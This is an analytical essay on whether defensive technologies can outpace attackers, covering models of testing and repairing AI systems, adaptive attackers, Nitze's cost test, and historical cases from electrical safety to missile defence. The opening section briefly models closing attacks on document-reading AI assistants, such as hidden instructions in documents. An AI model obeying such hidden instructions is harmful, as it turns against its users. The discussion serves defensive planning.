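Counting flaws can also make a defence look better than it is. An attacker who needs only one exploitable flaw will almost certainly have it whether there are nine or 25. Each side would have to find about 99.3% of all the flaws to bring the chance of even one exploitable flaw down to a half.

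### How long it takes to close every opening

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when a defender who keeps testing and repairing will have closed every possible attack. They have in mind AI systems such as assistants that read documents and use tools, where an attack might be an instruction hidden in a document. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and that in each round of testing, every attack that is still open has at least a probability ε of turning up. Any single attack then survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t. Adding these up over all N attacks gives

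**chance that some attack is still open after t rounds ≤ N(1 − ε)^t**

With 1,000 attacks and ε at 5%, this bound falls below 1% after 225 rounds. (Majumdar and Chavan also give a simpler, more cautious formula that requires 231 rounds, by which point the first bound is about 0.7%.) Running 225 rounds takes about seven and a half months at one a day, but more than four years at one a week, which is too slow if a dangerous capability spreads within two years.

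The number of attacks matters less than how hard they are to find. Having a million attacks instead of a thousand would raise the number of rounds needed to 360, whereas halving ε would raise it to 455. Here ε is the chance that a round finds the attack that is hardest to find. If testers quickly find almost everything but cannot find one kind of attack, ε is zero and there is no guarantee, so a funder may do better to pay for a different method of testing than for more of the same.

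The proof also assumes that the defender repairs each reported attack by the next round and that repairs last. The first assumption can be relaxed. If repairs work only half the time, and failed ones do no harm, the job takes about twice as long. Repairs that don't last are a more serious problem, and Majumdar and Chavan point out that later training can disrupt an AI model's safety training. If, for example, each closed attack has a 0.1% chance of reopening in any round, the number of open attacks will level off at about 20 of the 1,000 instead of falling to zero.

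Defenders need far fewer rounds of testing when each repair blocks a whole family of attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each round finds one at random. Blocking them one by one would take about 7,500 rounds on average, because towards the end nearly every round finds an attack that the defender has already blocked. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, the average is about 29 rounds.

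A defence cannot cover every attack if new ones keep appearing. Developers keep increasing the amount of text that an AI model can read at once, and longer texts make room for attacks that did not fit before. Majumdar and Chavan prove that, under their assumptions, the defender will eventually block any particular attack. But if new attacks never stop appearing, at least one may still work at any given time. If one new attack appeared each round and each working attack had a 5% chance of being blocked per round, the number of working attacks would level off at about 20.

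Full coverage may be unnecessary if attackers weigh costs against gains. Majumdar and Chavan also model a defender who chooses how fast to find flaws and how fast to repair them after a break-in, and an attacker who then chooses how hard to search. The attacker gives up once the product of the two speeds reaches a threshold, which rises with the value of a break-in and falls with the cost of searching. At a quarter of the threshold, the attacker still gets in half the time. Defenders may sensibly stop short of the threshold if reaching it would cost more than the losses from break-ins. An attacker who doesn't care about cost won't respond to the threshold.

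### When attackers adapt to the defence

Attackers also study particular defences and learn to evade them. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this for AI in cybersecurity. In the model, an attacker who invests in AI strengthens their attacks, whatever the defender does, and also makes the defender's AI less effective, for example by learning to evade a detector. This second effect benefits the attacker only if there is a defence to weaken, so a defender who invests more can increase the attacker's return on investing.

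Invented numbers in Bono's formula illustrate this. Suppose a break-in has a 50% chance of success when neither side uses AI, and an attacker can buy AI that makes attacks 20% more potent and halves the effectiveness of any AI defence. If the defender has no AI, buying it raises the attacker's chance from 50% to 55%, a gain of 5 percentage points. Against a moderate AI defence, the gain is 12 points, from 20% to 32%. Against a defence ten times that size, it is only 4 points, from 3% to 7%. Bono also finds that the attacker's best investment can rise and then fall as the defence grows. If attackers can wear defences down very easily, however, both sides spend heavily.

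The moderate defence in the example is still worth having, since 32% is much better than 55%. But a trial conducted before attackers adapted would show it preventing 60% of break-ins, whereas it prevents about 40% after they adapt. An estimate of a grant's value based on that trial would be about 50% too high.

Bono's main recommendation is to combine warnings from different systems. If one team divides its attention among ten systems, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times what it would be with one. If lessons from one system apply fully to the others, this disadvantage disappears, and if they help half as much, it shrinks from tenfold to 1.8-fold. Organisations could also pool their warnings, but each would get only a small part of the benefit, so Bono expects them to do too little of it. They have a much stronger incentive to buy protection that sends criminals to somebody else.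 Bono argues this last point informally and tests none of the model against data. Still, a funder who counts prevented losses should check whether the attacks stopped or just moved to another victim.

### Nitze's test of cost at the margin

Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, proposed in 1985 that a missile defence should have to survive an attack on itself and cost less to extend than the other side would have to spend on weapons to overcome the extension. If extending the defence were not cheaper, the other side would build more weapons.

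The test compares how much more attackers and defenders must each spend as the attack grows, because a defence that is cheap at first can become ruinously expensive to extend. Encryption with secret keys passes easily, since adding one bit to a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try and costs a bank almost nothing. Paying analysts $2 to check each suspicious message fails if criminals can generate those messages for a cent each.

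Whether a defence passes Nitze's test can depend on scale. In the illustration with 100 flaws, when each side finds 10%, one more discovery by the attacker adds 0.9 exploitable flaws on average, while one more by the defender removes only 0.1. If discoveries cost both sides the same, the defence fails the test by nine to one, but it passes by nine to one when each side finds 90%. A funder who applies the test to a small pilot could therefore reject a defence that would pass at full size. It makes more sense to apply the test at the scale the programme is aiming for, and then to ask whether anyone will pay to reach that scale.

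Nitze was thinking of two superpowers with comparable budgets. A rich country can stay safe from a small terrorist group for decades even if its defences cost more than the attacks they counter. A village clinic, however, might be unable to afford a defence that easily passes the test.

### Work that helps attackers too

Dual-use work is a difficulty for this strategy because a funder may end up paying for the attacker's tools. How much this matters depends partly on the share of flaws each side already finds. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds them independently, the exploitable ones are those that attackers find and defenders miss. A tool that raises both sides' share from 10% to 30% increases the number of exploitable flaws from 9 to 21, while one that raises it from 70% to 90% reduces the number from 21 to 9. If only defenders have the tool at first, going from 10% to 30% reduces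 the number from 9 to 7. A head start for defenders can therefore make an otherwise harmful tool mildly useful until attackers get it too.

Knowledge is harder to keep from attackers than tools are. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Ted Taylor, an American designer of nuclear weapons, told a journalist that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but refused to describe it. A physicist who read the interview then worked out the design. Nielsen thinks something similar happened with AI, where early warnings of danger seem to have inspired some founders of the leading companies.

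The argument against dual-use work is strongest when the work reveals a weakness that defenders can't fix quickly. A developer can often patch a software flaw within a week, while a gap in vaccine protection can take years to close. When the fix is slow, it is safer to fund the repair first, and to fund further study of the weakness only if the repair requires it.

### Objections from international relations

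The idea of an offence–defence balance comes from the study of war, where scholars have debated it for decades. The usual view, which the political scientist Robert Jervis set out in 1978, is that easy attack makes war more likely because states feel threatened and are tempted to strike first. James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013, also cited as a 1997 draft) argues that the history of military technology and organisation suggests the opposite. One possible reason is that easy attack makes a war's outcome less predictable, which may deter cautious leaders from starting one.

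*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, both do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can then keep the peace with little military spending. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short. Both states do worst in between, where deterrence requires heavy spending and the wars that do happen are long and destructive. So a defence that moves two rivals only part of the way from easy attack to easy defence might leave both worse off.

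An essay from The Course Correct applies such doubts to d/acc and similar programmes. It argues that there is no single balance between attack and defence, because the costs depend on who is fighting, over what and where. Two rivals have two balances, since either might attack. Suppose attacking costs country A three times as much as defending costs country B, but defending costs A six times as much as attacking costs B. B's defence looks strong, yet both countries get better value from attack than from defence.

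Strengthening a defence against one enemy can also embolden another. In an invented example from the essay, a country fortifies its borders against a neighbour's army. A second neighbour has a contagious biological weapon but has never used it, because the disease might spread back to its own people. The fortified borders remove that worry by keeping the disease in. Borders are unlikely to contain an epidemic, though. A more realistic example of a destabilising defence is a missile shield, because its owner may be tempted to strike first.

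The author still wants some defences, along with more attention to alliances, political institutions and the investigation of threats. The author also concedes that some conflicts have an obvious attacker, such as a lone terrorist with a pathogen. The objections are much weaker in those cases, because better masks don't provoke a pre-emptive war. The objections are strongest for defences that one great power builds against another.

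### Whether the balance has ever moved much

All this may matter less than it seems, because *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) found little historical evidence of large shifts in that balance, even after technological revolutions. Computing has become cheaper by seven orders of magnitude, for example, but the global death rate from war has no obvious long-run trend.

In a reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe accepts that the lack of a trend is interesting but doubts that it is reassuring. Deaths in war don't measure the balance well, since a strong defence can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. Control of territory may be a better measure, and it suggests that the balance has changed. Russia, Canada, China and the United States hold about 30% of the world's land, whereas O'Keefe is confident that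 the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago held far less than 1%. Even a brief advantage for attackers can do lasting harm, because people whose state a conqueror has destroyed gain nothing if the balance later returns to normal.

O'Keefe adds that the worst wars have become deadlier. No known war before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several have in each century since. A reader objected that this may show only that wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's population, by the reader's figure, but barely affected the global rate. O'Keefe called this a good point, and it does weaken the claim that weapons have outgrown defences, though global wars are no less deadly for the people caught in them.

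Tabarrok's follow-up, *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, offers an explanation for the stability. If $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than its carriers are worth. The more value a new weapon threatens to destroy, the more its potential victims can afford to spend on stopping it.

This is a good reason to expect defenders to respond, but a poor argument against funding defences. The balance may have stayed level because people kept paying for countermeasures. The argument also works better for navies than for epidemics, because a navy owns its carriers and has a budget to protect them, while the victims of a pandemic are scattered across the world and can't easily pool their money in advance. Finally, the argument assumes that an affordable countermeasure exists.

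### Technologies with no affordable defence

Some technologies may have no defence that holds as attackers grow stronger. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, proposed in 2019, is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself enough to leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone abhors, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

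His best-known example is a history in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but nobody could have known beforehand that a bomb would take that much effort. Nielsen calculates that electricity equal to the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000, so energy was never the obstacle. We are protected because nobody knows an easy way to make the plutonium.

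Even very good defences would fail in such a world. If a thousand groups a year tried to use a weapon like this, and defences had a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63% a year. Most of the protection would then have to come from delay, control of materials and policing.

Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "friendly world", in which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear, and thinks many disagreements about catastrophic risk depend on which world people believe they live in. He argues that dangerous weapons usually come from people who understand what they are looking for, and that directed search finds things chance would not find in billions of years. This is his reply to the argument that chance would already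 have produced a simple recipe for ruin if one existed.

More encouragingly for funders, he also argues that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends on conditions in the world as well as on physics. A virus that could start a pandemic in one population might not spread in another whose immune systems already recognise it. Some defences could therefore make a recipe unworkable, provided they are in place before anyone tries it.

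### Questions to ask of any defence

Few defences will do well on all of these questions, and a weak answer to one need not rule a defence out. But a funder should be able to answer each question for a particular attack and a particular defender.

- Can the defender cover every place where an attack could get through, at a price somebody will pay? If not, growth on both sides may go on helping the attacker.
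- Do fixes reach the people at risk, and do they last?
- Does the defender close openings faster than new ones appear?
- At the planned scale, does the next piece of defence cost less than the attack it cancels out? If not, can the defender afford the difference indefinitely?
- How much does the defence prevent after attackers have had time to study it? Trials against last year's attacks can't answer this.
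- Who else benefits? The estimate should subtract any help the work gives to attackers, any attacks that move to other victims, and any added risk that the defence's owner will start a fight.
- How bad is a single failure? Stopping 99% of attempts is excellent against credit-card fraud, and nowhere near enough if the remaining 1% can start a pandemic.

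## Past defences that reduced the harm

Four of the better-known successes in protecting people from a dangerous technology are electrical safety, replacements for the chemicals that destroy ozone, sulphur scrubbers, and ciphers that resist quantum computers. Only the scrubbers and ciphers are defensive technologies in the strict sense. Insulation and circuit breakers are safety technologies, because they make the electrical system less dangerous, and the ozone-friendly chemicals are substitutes. But all four needed someone to fund the research and someone to get the result used, and funders of defences face the same two problems.

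### Electrical safety

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station began supplying part of Manhattan with electricity in 1882, and fires and electrocutions followed in cities across the United States. The basic remedies were insulation, which keeps people from touching a live wire, and fuses or breakers, which cut the current before the wire gets hot enough to start a fire.

Fire insurers paid for much of the early testing of electrical products because they had to cover the damage from fires. In 1894 they backed a small laboratory in Chicago that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and lists the ones that pass. The first National Electrical Code, a set of rules for safe wiring, came out in 1897. Insurers could refuse to cover a badly wired building, and state and local governments wrote the Code into law. The rules protected tenants who knew nothing about wiring and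 had no say in what the landlord installed.

An ordinary circuit breaker doesn't trip when a small current passes through a person, even though that current can kill. Devices that detect this leakage and cut the power in a fraction of a second entered the National Electrical Code only around 1970, almost ninety years after the Pearl Street power station opened.

Hardly anyone doubts that electricity became much safer, but it is hard to measure how much these defences achieved. Electricity spread to nearly every home while it was becoming safer, so a count of deaths would understate the improvement. Doctors also got better at treating burns and stopped hearts, which would have reduced deaths even without the defences.

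### Are fire and electricity good precedents for AI?

Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, uses this history to argue that society can adapt to AI. He was writing for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and now makes grants for defences against AI's risks. He writes that fire burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Electricity became safe through insulation, breakers, testing laboratories and the Code. He argues that no general-purpose technology has ever become safe on its own, and he expects AI to need a similar set of protections.

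No single invention reduced the harm on its own, and institutions mattered as much as devices. For example, builders had known for thousands of years that brick burns less readily than wood, but Londoners kept building in timber until the law required brick or stone after the fire of 1666.

Zaremba also admits "one critical difference": fire resilience took millennia and electricity resilience took decades, whereas AI leaves only years. This difference weakens the precedent more than he acknowledges. Even the first edition of the Code came 15 years after Pearl Street, while a dangerous AI capability may spread to almost anyone within several months to two years. Waiting was also less dangerous with electricity than it would be with an engineered pandemic, because each electrical accident was local.

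Unlike criminals who use AI, electrical faults also don't adapt to the defences against them. A circuit breaker design that stops overloads in one house will stop them in every similar house, and will still do so in fifty years. Arsonists can adapt, but their methods have changed little. Criminals who use AI to write fraudulent messages can test them against the filters and try again the same afternoon.

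Zaremba lists four general-purpose technologies (fire, the printing press, electricity and the internet) and writes that each followed a similar pattern, but his account of how people made them safe covers only fire and electricity. The internet is the closest of the four to AI. Criminals still break into the computer systems of hospitals and banks after several decades of work on internet security, so a reader who started from that example would be much less confident in the pattern.

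The history supports the weaker claim that protective devices come into general use when an insurer or a law requires them, but it gives little reason to expect that protections against AI will arrive in time.

### Replacing the chemicals that destroy ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere. Sunlight there would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

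Chemical companies paid for much of the research on substitutes, and were more interested in it when regulation seemed likely. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for alternatives in the 1970s but largely stopped in the early 1980s, when new American rules seemed unlikely. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". DuPont resumed its search in 1986 as a treaty came closer.

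Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the warning, and every country has since ratified it. The treaty guaranteed a market for the substitutes by setting dates by which countries had to stop making and using the old chemicals. Richer countries also pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Countries had also just agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

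The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than the chemical industry changed, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen only about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole. The 2022 international assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Scientists repeat the assessment every four years, and the next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

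The ozone holes of 2025 and 2026 show how hard it is to judge a programme like the Montreal Protocol from its visible results. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in decades. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes this mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air and prolonged the reactions that destroy ozone. An evaluator who saw only these two years might conclude that the treaty had stopped working, although ozone-depleting chemicals declined throughout.

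A better test is how large the hole would have been in the same weather with more of the chemicals in the air. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, gives an estimate in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The hole peaked at 10.5 million square miles in 2026, and he thinks it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles (roughly 10% to 19%) larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. This difference understates what the treaty has achieved, since without a treaty the chemicals would probably have kept rising after 2000.

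The treaty also has a gap. Negotiators exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because they thought only about 0.5% would escape and that production would fall. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Communications* which found that this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. Together these figures imply emissions about 19 times as high as the old assumption would have given for the year 2000. The study estimates that this could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. (The magazine gives the new date as 2073. That fits poorly with the 2040 date for most of the world, so the study probably measures recovery differently, and the length of the delay is more informative than the date.)

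Some of the substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 countries amended the treaty to reduce them as well. Atmospheric measurements of one of these gases, HFC-23, still don't match what countries report emitting. A funder who supports a substitute should therefore expect to keep paying for monitoring after the original problem seems to be under control.

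### Sulphur scrubbers

Coal contains sulphur, which forms sulphur dioxide when the coal burns. The gas irritates the eyes, nose and throat, contributes to acid rain, and helped cause the deadly smogs in Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948 and London in 1952. A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from flue gas using a material, such as wet limestone, that reacts with it.

Power stations in London used scrubbers as early as 1926, but four decades later American utilities were still building tall chimneys that spread sulphur dioxide over a wider area. A scrubber costs the plant's owner money, but the benefit goes to people downwind, and the owner's customers won't pay extra for it.

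*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) examines how much American research funding and regulation each drove improvements in scrubbers and related technologies. The federal government had paid for research since 1955, but inventors filed no more than four relevant patents a year until 1970. Congress required national air-quality standards that year, and inventors filed at least 76 patents a year after that. The number of companies selling scrubbers in the United States rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

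They also ran regressions on 2,681 patents from 1887 to 1997. Regulation, including one serious but failed attempt to pass a law, accounted for 39% of the year-to-year variation in patenting, while public research spending accounted for 4%. In a smaller, more carefully selected set of 1,237 patents, regulation accounted for 64% and research spending for almost none.

These percentages probably exaggerate the difference. Taylor and colleagues represented regulation with a variable that they switched on only for the years when inventors were likely to be responding strongly to a government action. This gave them some freedom to match the peaks in patenting, which they didn't have with the spending figures. Patents also miss much of what public research produces. In 1972, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for three prototype scrubbers at a power station in the Tennessee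 Valley, a site that Taylor and colleagues describe as key to the scrubbers now used worldwide. Engineers can learn a lot at such a site without patenting anything. The jump in patents around 1970 is stronger evidence than the regressions, because the government had already been funding research for 15 years.

Research and regulation were also harder to separate than the regressions suggest, because the 1971 standards for new plants prompted some of the research, which then helped to defend them. Utilities challenged the standards in court, arguing that scrubbers were not yet proven. The EPA accelerated its research to prove that they worked, and public spending peaked in fiscal year 1975.

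Scrubbers improved greatly once plants had to run them. Early models corroded and clogged, and operators sometimes had to shut down a unit after a few days to clear it with jackhammers or dynamite. In the 1980s utilities began to hire chemical engineers and train specialist operators. Taylor and colleagues studied 88 American plants with long operating records and found that each doubling of the total electricity generated with scrubbers cut operating costs by 17%. The capital cost of a scrubber for a standard plant halved over about twenty years. By 1989 the best scrubbers removed 95% of the sulphur dioxide, and world capacity had grown from almost nothing to about 110 gigawatts in 25 years.

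The economist David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* used data from individual plants and found that patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run, but found little evidence that they made scrubbers remove more pollution. A plant that already met its legal limit had no reason to pay for cleaner gas. The best new scrubbers could still become more efficient without any particular patent improving the typical plant. The findings suggest that companies invent what the rules reward, and the rules of the 1970s and 1980s mostly rewarded cheaper compliance.

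The details of the rules also affected which ways of cutting sulphur companies developed and used. The EPA's 1979 standards required new plants to remove 70% to 90% of their sulphur dioxide. Patents for cleaning coal before burning it then fell steeply, since that method removed less than 30% of the sulphur. But the standards applied only to new or heavily modified plants, and utilities responded by relying on their old ones. In 1990 Congress introduced tradable permits that covered existing plants too. Many utilities met the new limits by switching to low-sulphur coal, and companies that had developed cheaper "dry" scrubbers in anticipation of a different law lost their market. Because of the switch to low-sulphur coal, a fall in national sulphur emissions after 1990 can't be credited entirely to scrubbers.

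Taylor and colleagues warn against a policy of funding research and waiting for the technology to mature before requiring anyone to use it. Their evidence supports the warning for defences that benefit someone other than the buyer. It is less relevant to a company protecting its own files, which has a reason to buy the defence even if no rule requires it.

### Ciphers that resist quantum computers

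In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered a method that would let a large enough quantum computer quickly factor very large numbers. RSA, one of the most widely used forms of public-key encryption, is secure only if nobody can do this, and Shor's method would also break the main alternatives to RSA. Researchers therefore knew precisely how the encryption could be broken before anyone had a machine that could do it, and no such machine is known to exist today.

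Universities, companies and governments paid for the research on replacements. In 2016 NIST, the American standards agency, invited cryptographers worldwide to submit designs, and their rivals spent years trying to break them. Some attacks came late. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers in Belgium, broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer, after it had survived several rounds of review. This was a good outcome because hardly anyone was relying on SIKE yet.

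NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. One lets two computers agree on a secret key, and the other two are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update. The key-agreement standard and one of the signature standards rely on the mathematics of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions (US Department of Commerce, 2024). The other signature standard uses hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. It should remain secure even if someone finds a fast way to solve the lattice problems. NIST was still evaluating about 15 backups at the time, but according to the trade publication CPO Magazine, it told organisations to switch to the new standards as soon as possible and not to wait for more.

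As of late 2026, the migration is furthest along where a few large companies can make the change for everyone. The major web browsers already use the new key agreement with any site that supports it, mostly without their users knowing. Migration is slower for digital signatures, which require many organisations to change together, and slowest for rarely updated equipment such as industrial controllers. Many organisations must first find out where they use the old algorithms. NIST plans to discourage those algorithms and then remove them from its standards by 2035, with high-risk systems moving much earlier. The US National Security Agency has set the same deadline for US national security systems.

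Whether 2035 is soon enough depends on how long a secret has to last. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer is available. Information is therefore at risk if

**years until the switch + years it must stay secret > years until a code-breaking quantum computer**

Suppose a hospital switches in 2035 and its records must stay private for another 20 years. The last records it sends under the old encryption are safe only if no computer can break that encryption before 2055. In 2024 CPO Magazine reported warnings from researchers that such a computer could appear in as little as eight to ten years, between 2032 and 2034. On that estimate, information sent just before the switch could be exposed even if it needs to stay secret for only a day. Replacing signatures is less urgent in this respect, because an attacker can forge one only if the computer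 exists while people still trust the old signatures.

The new ciphers have not yet prevented any known loss, and they can't until someone is able to carry out the attacks they are designed to stop. In the meantime, a funder can measure progress by counting the candidate ciphers that have withstood attempts to break them and the systems that have switched to the new ciphers.

### What the successes have in common

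All four programmes took a long time, even to reach a first general rule or standard.

| Case | Warning or early harm | First general rule or standard | Years between | Later progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electrical safety | 1882, Pearl Street opens | 1897, first Code | 15 | New devices still entering the Code around 1970 |
| Ozone | 1974, chemists' warning | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 | 99.5% of the chemicals phased out by 2026 |
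| Scrubbers | 1948, Donora smog | 1970, national air-quality law | 22 | Best models remove 95% by 1989 |
| Post-quantum ciphers | 1994, Shor's method | 2024, NIST standards | 30 | Old algorithms due for removal by 2035 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice (London had bad smogs long before 1948), but no reasonable starting date would shorten the intervals to two years.

In each case people also knew how the harm came about. Engineers could overload a wire on a bench and watch the breaker trip, and chemists could check whether a substitute released chlorine. That knowledge let them test a proposed remedy before relying on it, and gave lawmakers something definite to require.

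Each programme also had a buyer or a mandate. The insurers were the only buyers who profited directly from preventing the harm, and they started paying without any law. CFC producers and utilities needed rules, or at least the expectation of rules. Early funding probably made the most difference for the ciphers, because research came well before demand. More research money for scrubbers in the 1960s would probably have done little without a law.

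These shared features are probably helpful, and perhaps necessary, but they may not be enough for a programme to succeed. All four programmes succeeded or seem likely to, and failed programmes may also have had a well-understood threat, a mandate and plenty of time.

The biggest difference is that only the ciphers face an opponent who adapts. Utilities looked for ways around the scrubber rules, and some companies have traded banned chemicals illegally, but they were trying to avoid the cost of the remedy, not to defeat it. Sulphur dioxide still reacts with limestone as it did in 1926, whereas a cipher can fail overnight if a mathematician finds a new attack. Many systems therefore now combine an old cipher with a new one, so that an eavesdropper has to break both, and security engineers advise building software in which ciphers are easy to replace. Eavesdroppers can also look for connections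 that still accept the old ciphers, so a bank that has switched may remain exposed through a supplier that hasn't.

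## Past defences that fell short

American missile defence has fallen short despite a well-understood threat, a committed buyer and plenty of time. Since 1957 the United States has spent more than $400 billion (in 2020 dollars) on it, mostly to stop intercontinental missiles. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a review by physicists and engineers, found that none of these systems has proved effective against a realistic attack with such missiles.

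### Missile defence

President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, hoping to make nuclear missiles useless. One aim was to hit missiles in the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, while their engines are still burning. No effective system came out of that work. Nitze's test, that adding to a defence must cost less than overcoming the addition, dates from this programme.

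The system that the United States eventually deployed, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, is much smaller. Its 44 interceptors in Alaska and California are designed to stop a limited attack by a country such as North Korea. Each interceptor carries a device about 1.4 metres long into space, where the device should collide with a warhead during the 20 to 30 minutes it coasts towards its target. The American Physical Society puts the system's expected cost at around $90 billion.

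President George W. Bush wanted the US missile defence system in place by 2004, so the Pentagon exempted it from the usual rule that weapons must pass flight tests before purchase. Most of the interceptors were installed in silos before their design had ever hit a target.

Since 1999 the interceptors have destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests, and the tests were easy. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. In every successful test, planners chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to tell them apart by brightness. Planners have never tried the system against several missiles at once. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million and a failure is very public, so officials have little reason to make the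 tests harder.

The plan is to fire four or five interceptors at each warhead, which makes a 55% hit rate less of a problem. If their failures were independent, four interceptors would stop a warhead about 96% of the time. Ten missiles would use up 40 of the 44 interceptors, and there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one warhead got through. A single convincing decoy on each missile would raise the number of interceptors needed to 80. The failures also may not be independent. Firing more interceptors doesn't help if they all have the same design flaw or chase the same decoy.

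Decoys are cheap to make because there is no air in space to slow light objects down, so a balloon coated with aluminium travels alongside the warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a similar balloon. The interceptor's own sensor detects all these objects as points of light about a minute before impact, and can't distinguish their shapes until the last few seconds. An attacker could also blind the radars by setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude. In 1999, five years before the deployment deadline, American intelligence agencies judged that countries new to long-range missiles would probably have decoys and other countermeasures by the time they flight-tested them.

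In 2012 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, called the system "deficient with respect to all its fundamental precepts of a cost-effective defense". They recommended new interceptors and radars and a different way of using them. The Pentagon chose smaller improvements instead.

Hitting a missile in its boost phase would avoid the decoy problem, because the missile hasn't released any decoys yet. But the interceptor has to arrive within about two to four minutes of launch, and bases on land or at sea are usually too far away. Interceptors in low orbit can pass close enough, but each one spends most of its time over other parts of the world. The American Physical Society calculates that a defence would need at least 400 in orbit to stop a single Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuelled North Korean missile. It would need 1,600 for a Hwasong-18, whose solid fuel burns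 out sooner. To stop ten missiles launched together, it would need ten times as many. These figures are for interceptors that fire almost automatically, with no time for anyone to check whether the launch is an attack.

Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003) had already reported much the same conclusion from an earlier study by the American Physical Society, and in 2012 the National Academies advised the Pentagon to stop spending money on boost-phase defence.

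### Golden Dome and the cost of stopping one more missile

Space-based interceptors are now central to Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a national missile shield. He put its cost at $175 billion in May 2025. The programme's director later estimated $185 billion over ten years, as The Fiscal Times' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026) reports. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years and attributed about 60% of that to the interceptors. Without them, the total would fall to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026).

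These estimates cover different periods and probably different designs. Hussein (2026) reports for the Associated Press that CBO costed "one illustrative approach", not a specific proposal by the administration. The director, General Michael Guetlein, has complained that outside analysts simply multiply the cost of older systems. He has also told Congress that the boost-phase interceptors will not go into production unless they are affordable.

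CBO's design fails Nitze's test by a very wide margin. It has 7,800 interceptors in orbit but could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. If the space layer costs about $720 billion, that is $72 billion for each missile launched at the same moment. Even if an extra missile cost the attacker $500 million, the defender would have to spend more than 140 times as much to cancel it out. (This uses the average cost, and mass production should make later interceptors cheaper, but hardly a hundred times cheaper.)

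The ground-based system does badly on the same test. The Pentagon expects to pay $18 billion over the lifetime of 31 new interceptors, or about $580 million each. Firing four at a single target, whether a warhead or a decoy balloon, would use up $2.3 billion worth.

Rivals have also responded to American missile defence. Russia has announced several weapons designed to get past it, including an underwater drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and China seems to be building hundreds of new missile silos. Missile defence is probably not the only reason, but rivals can react to a defence long before it works.

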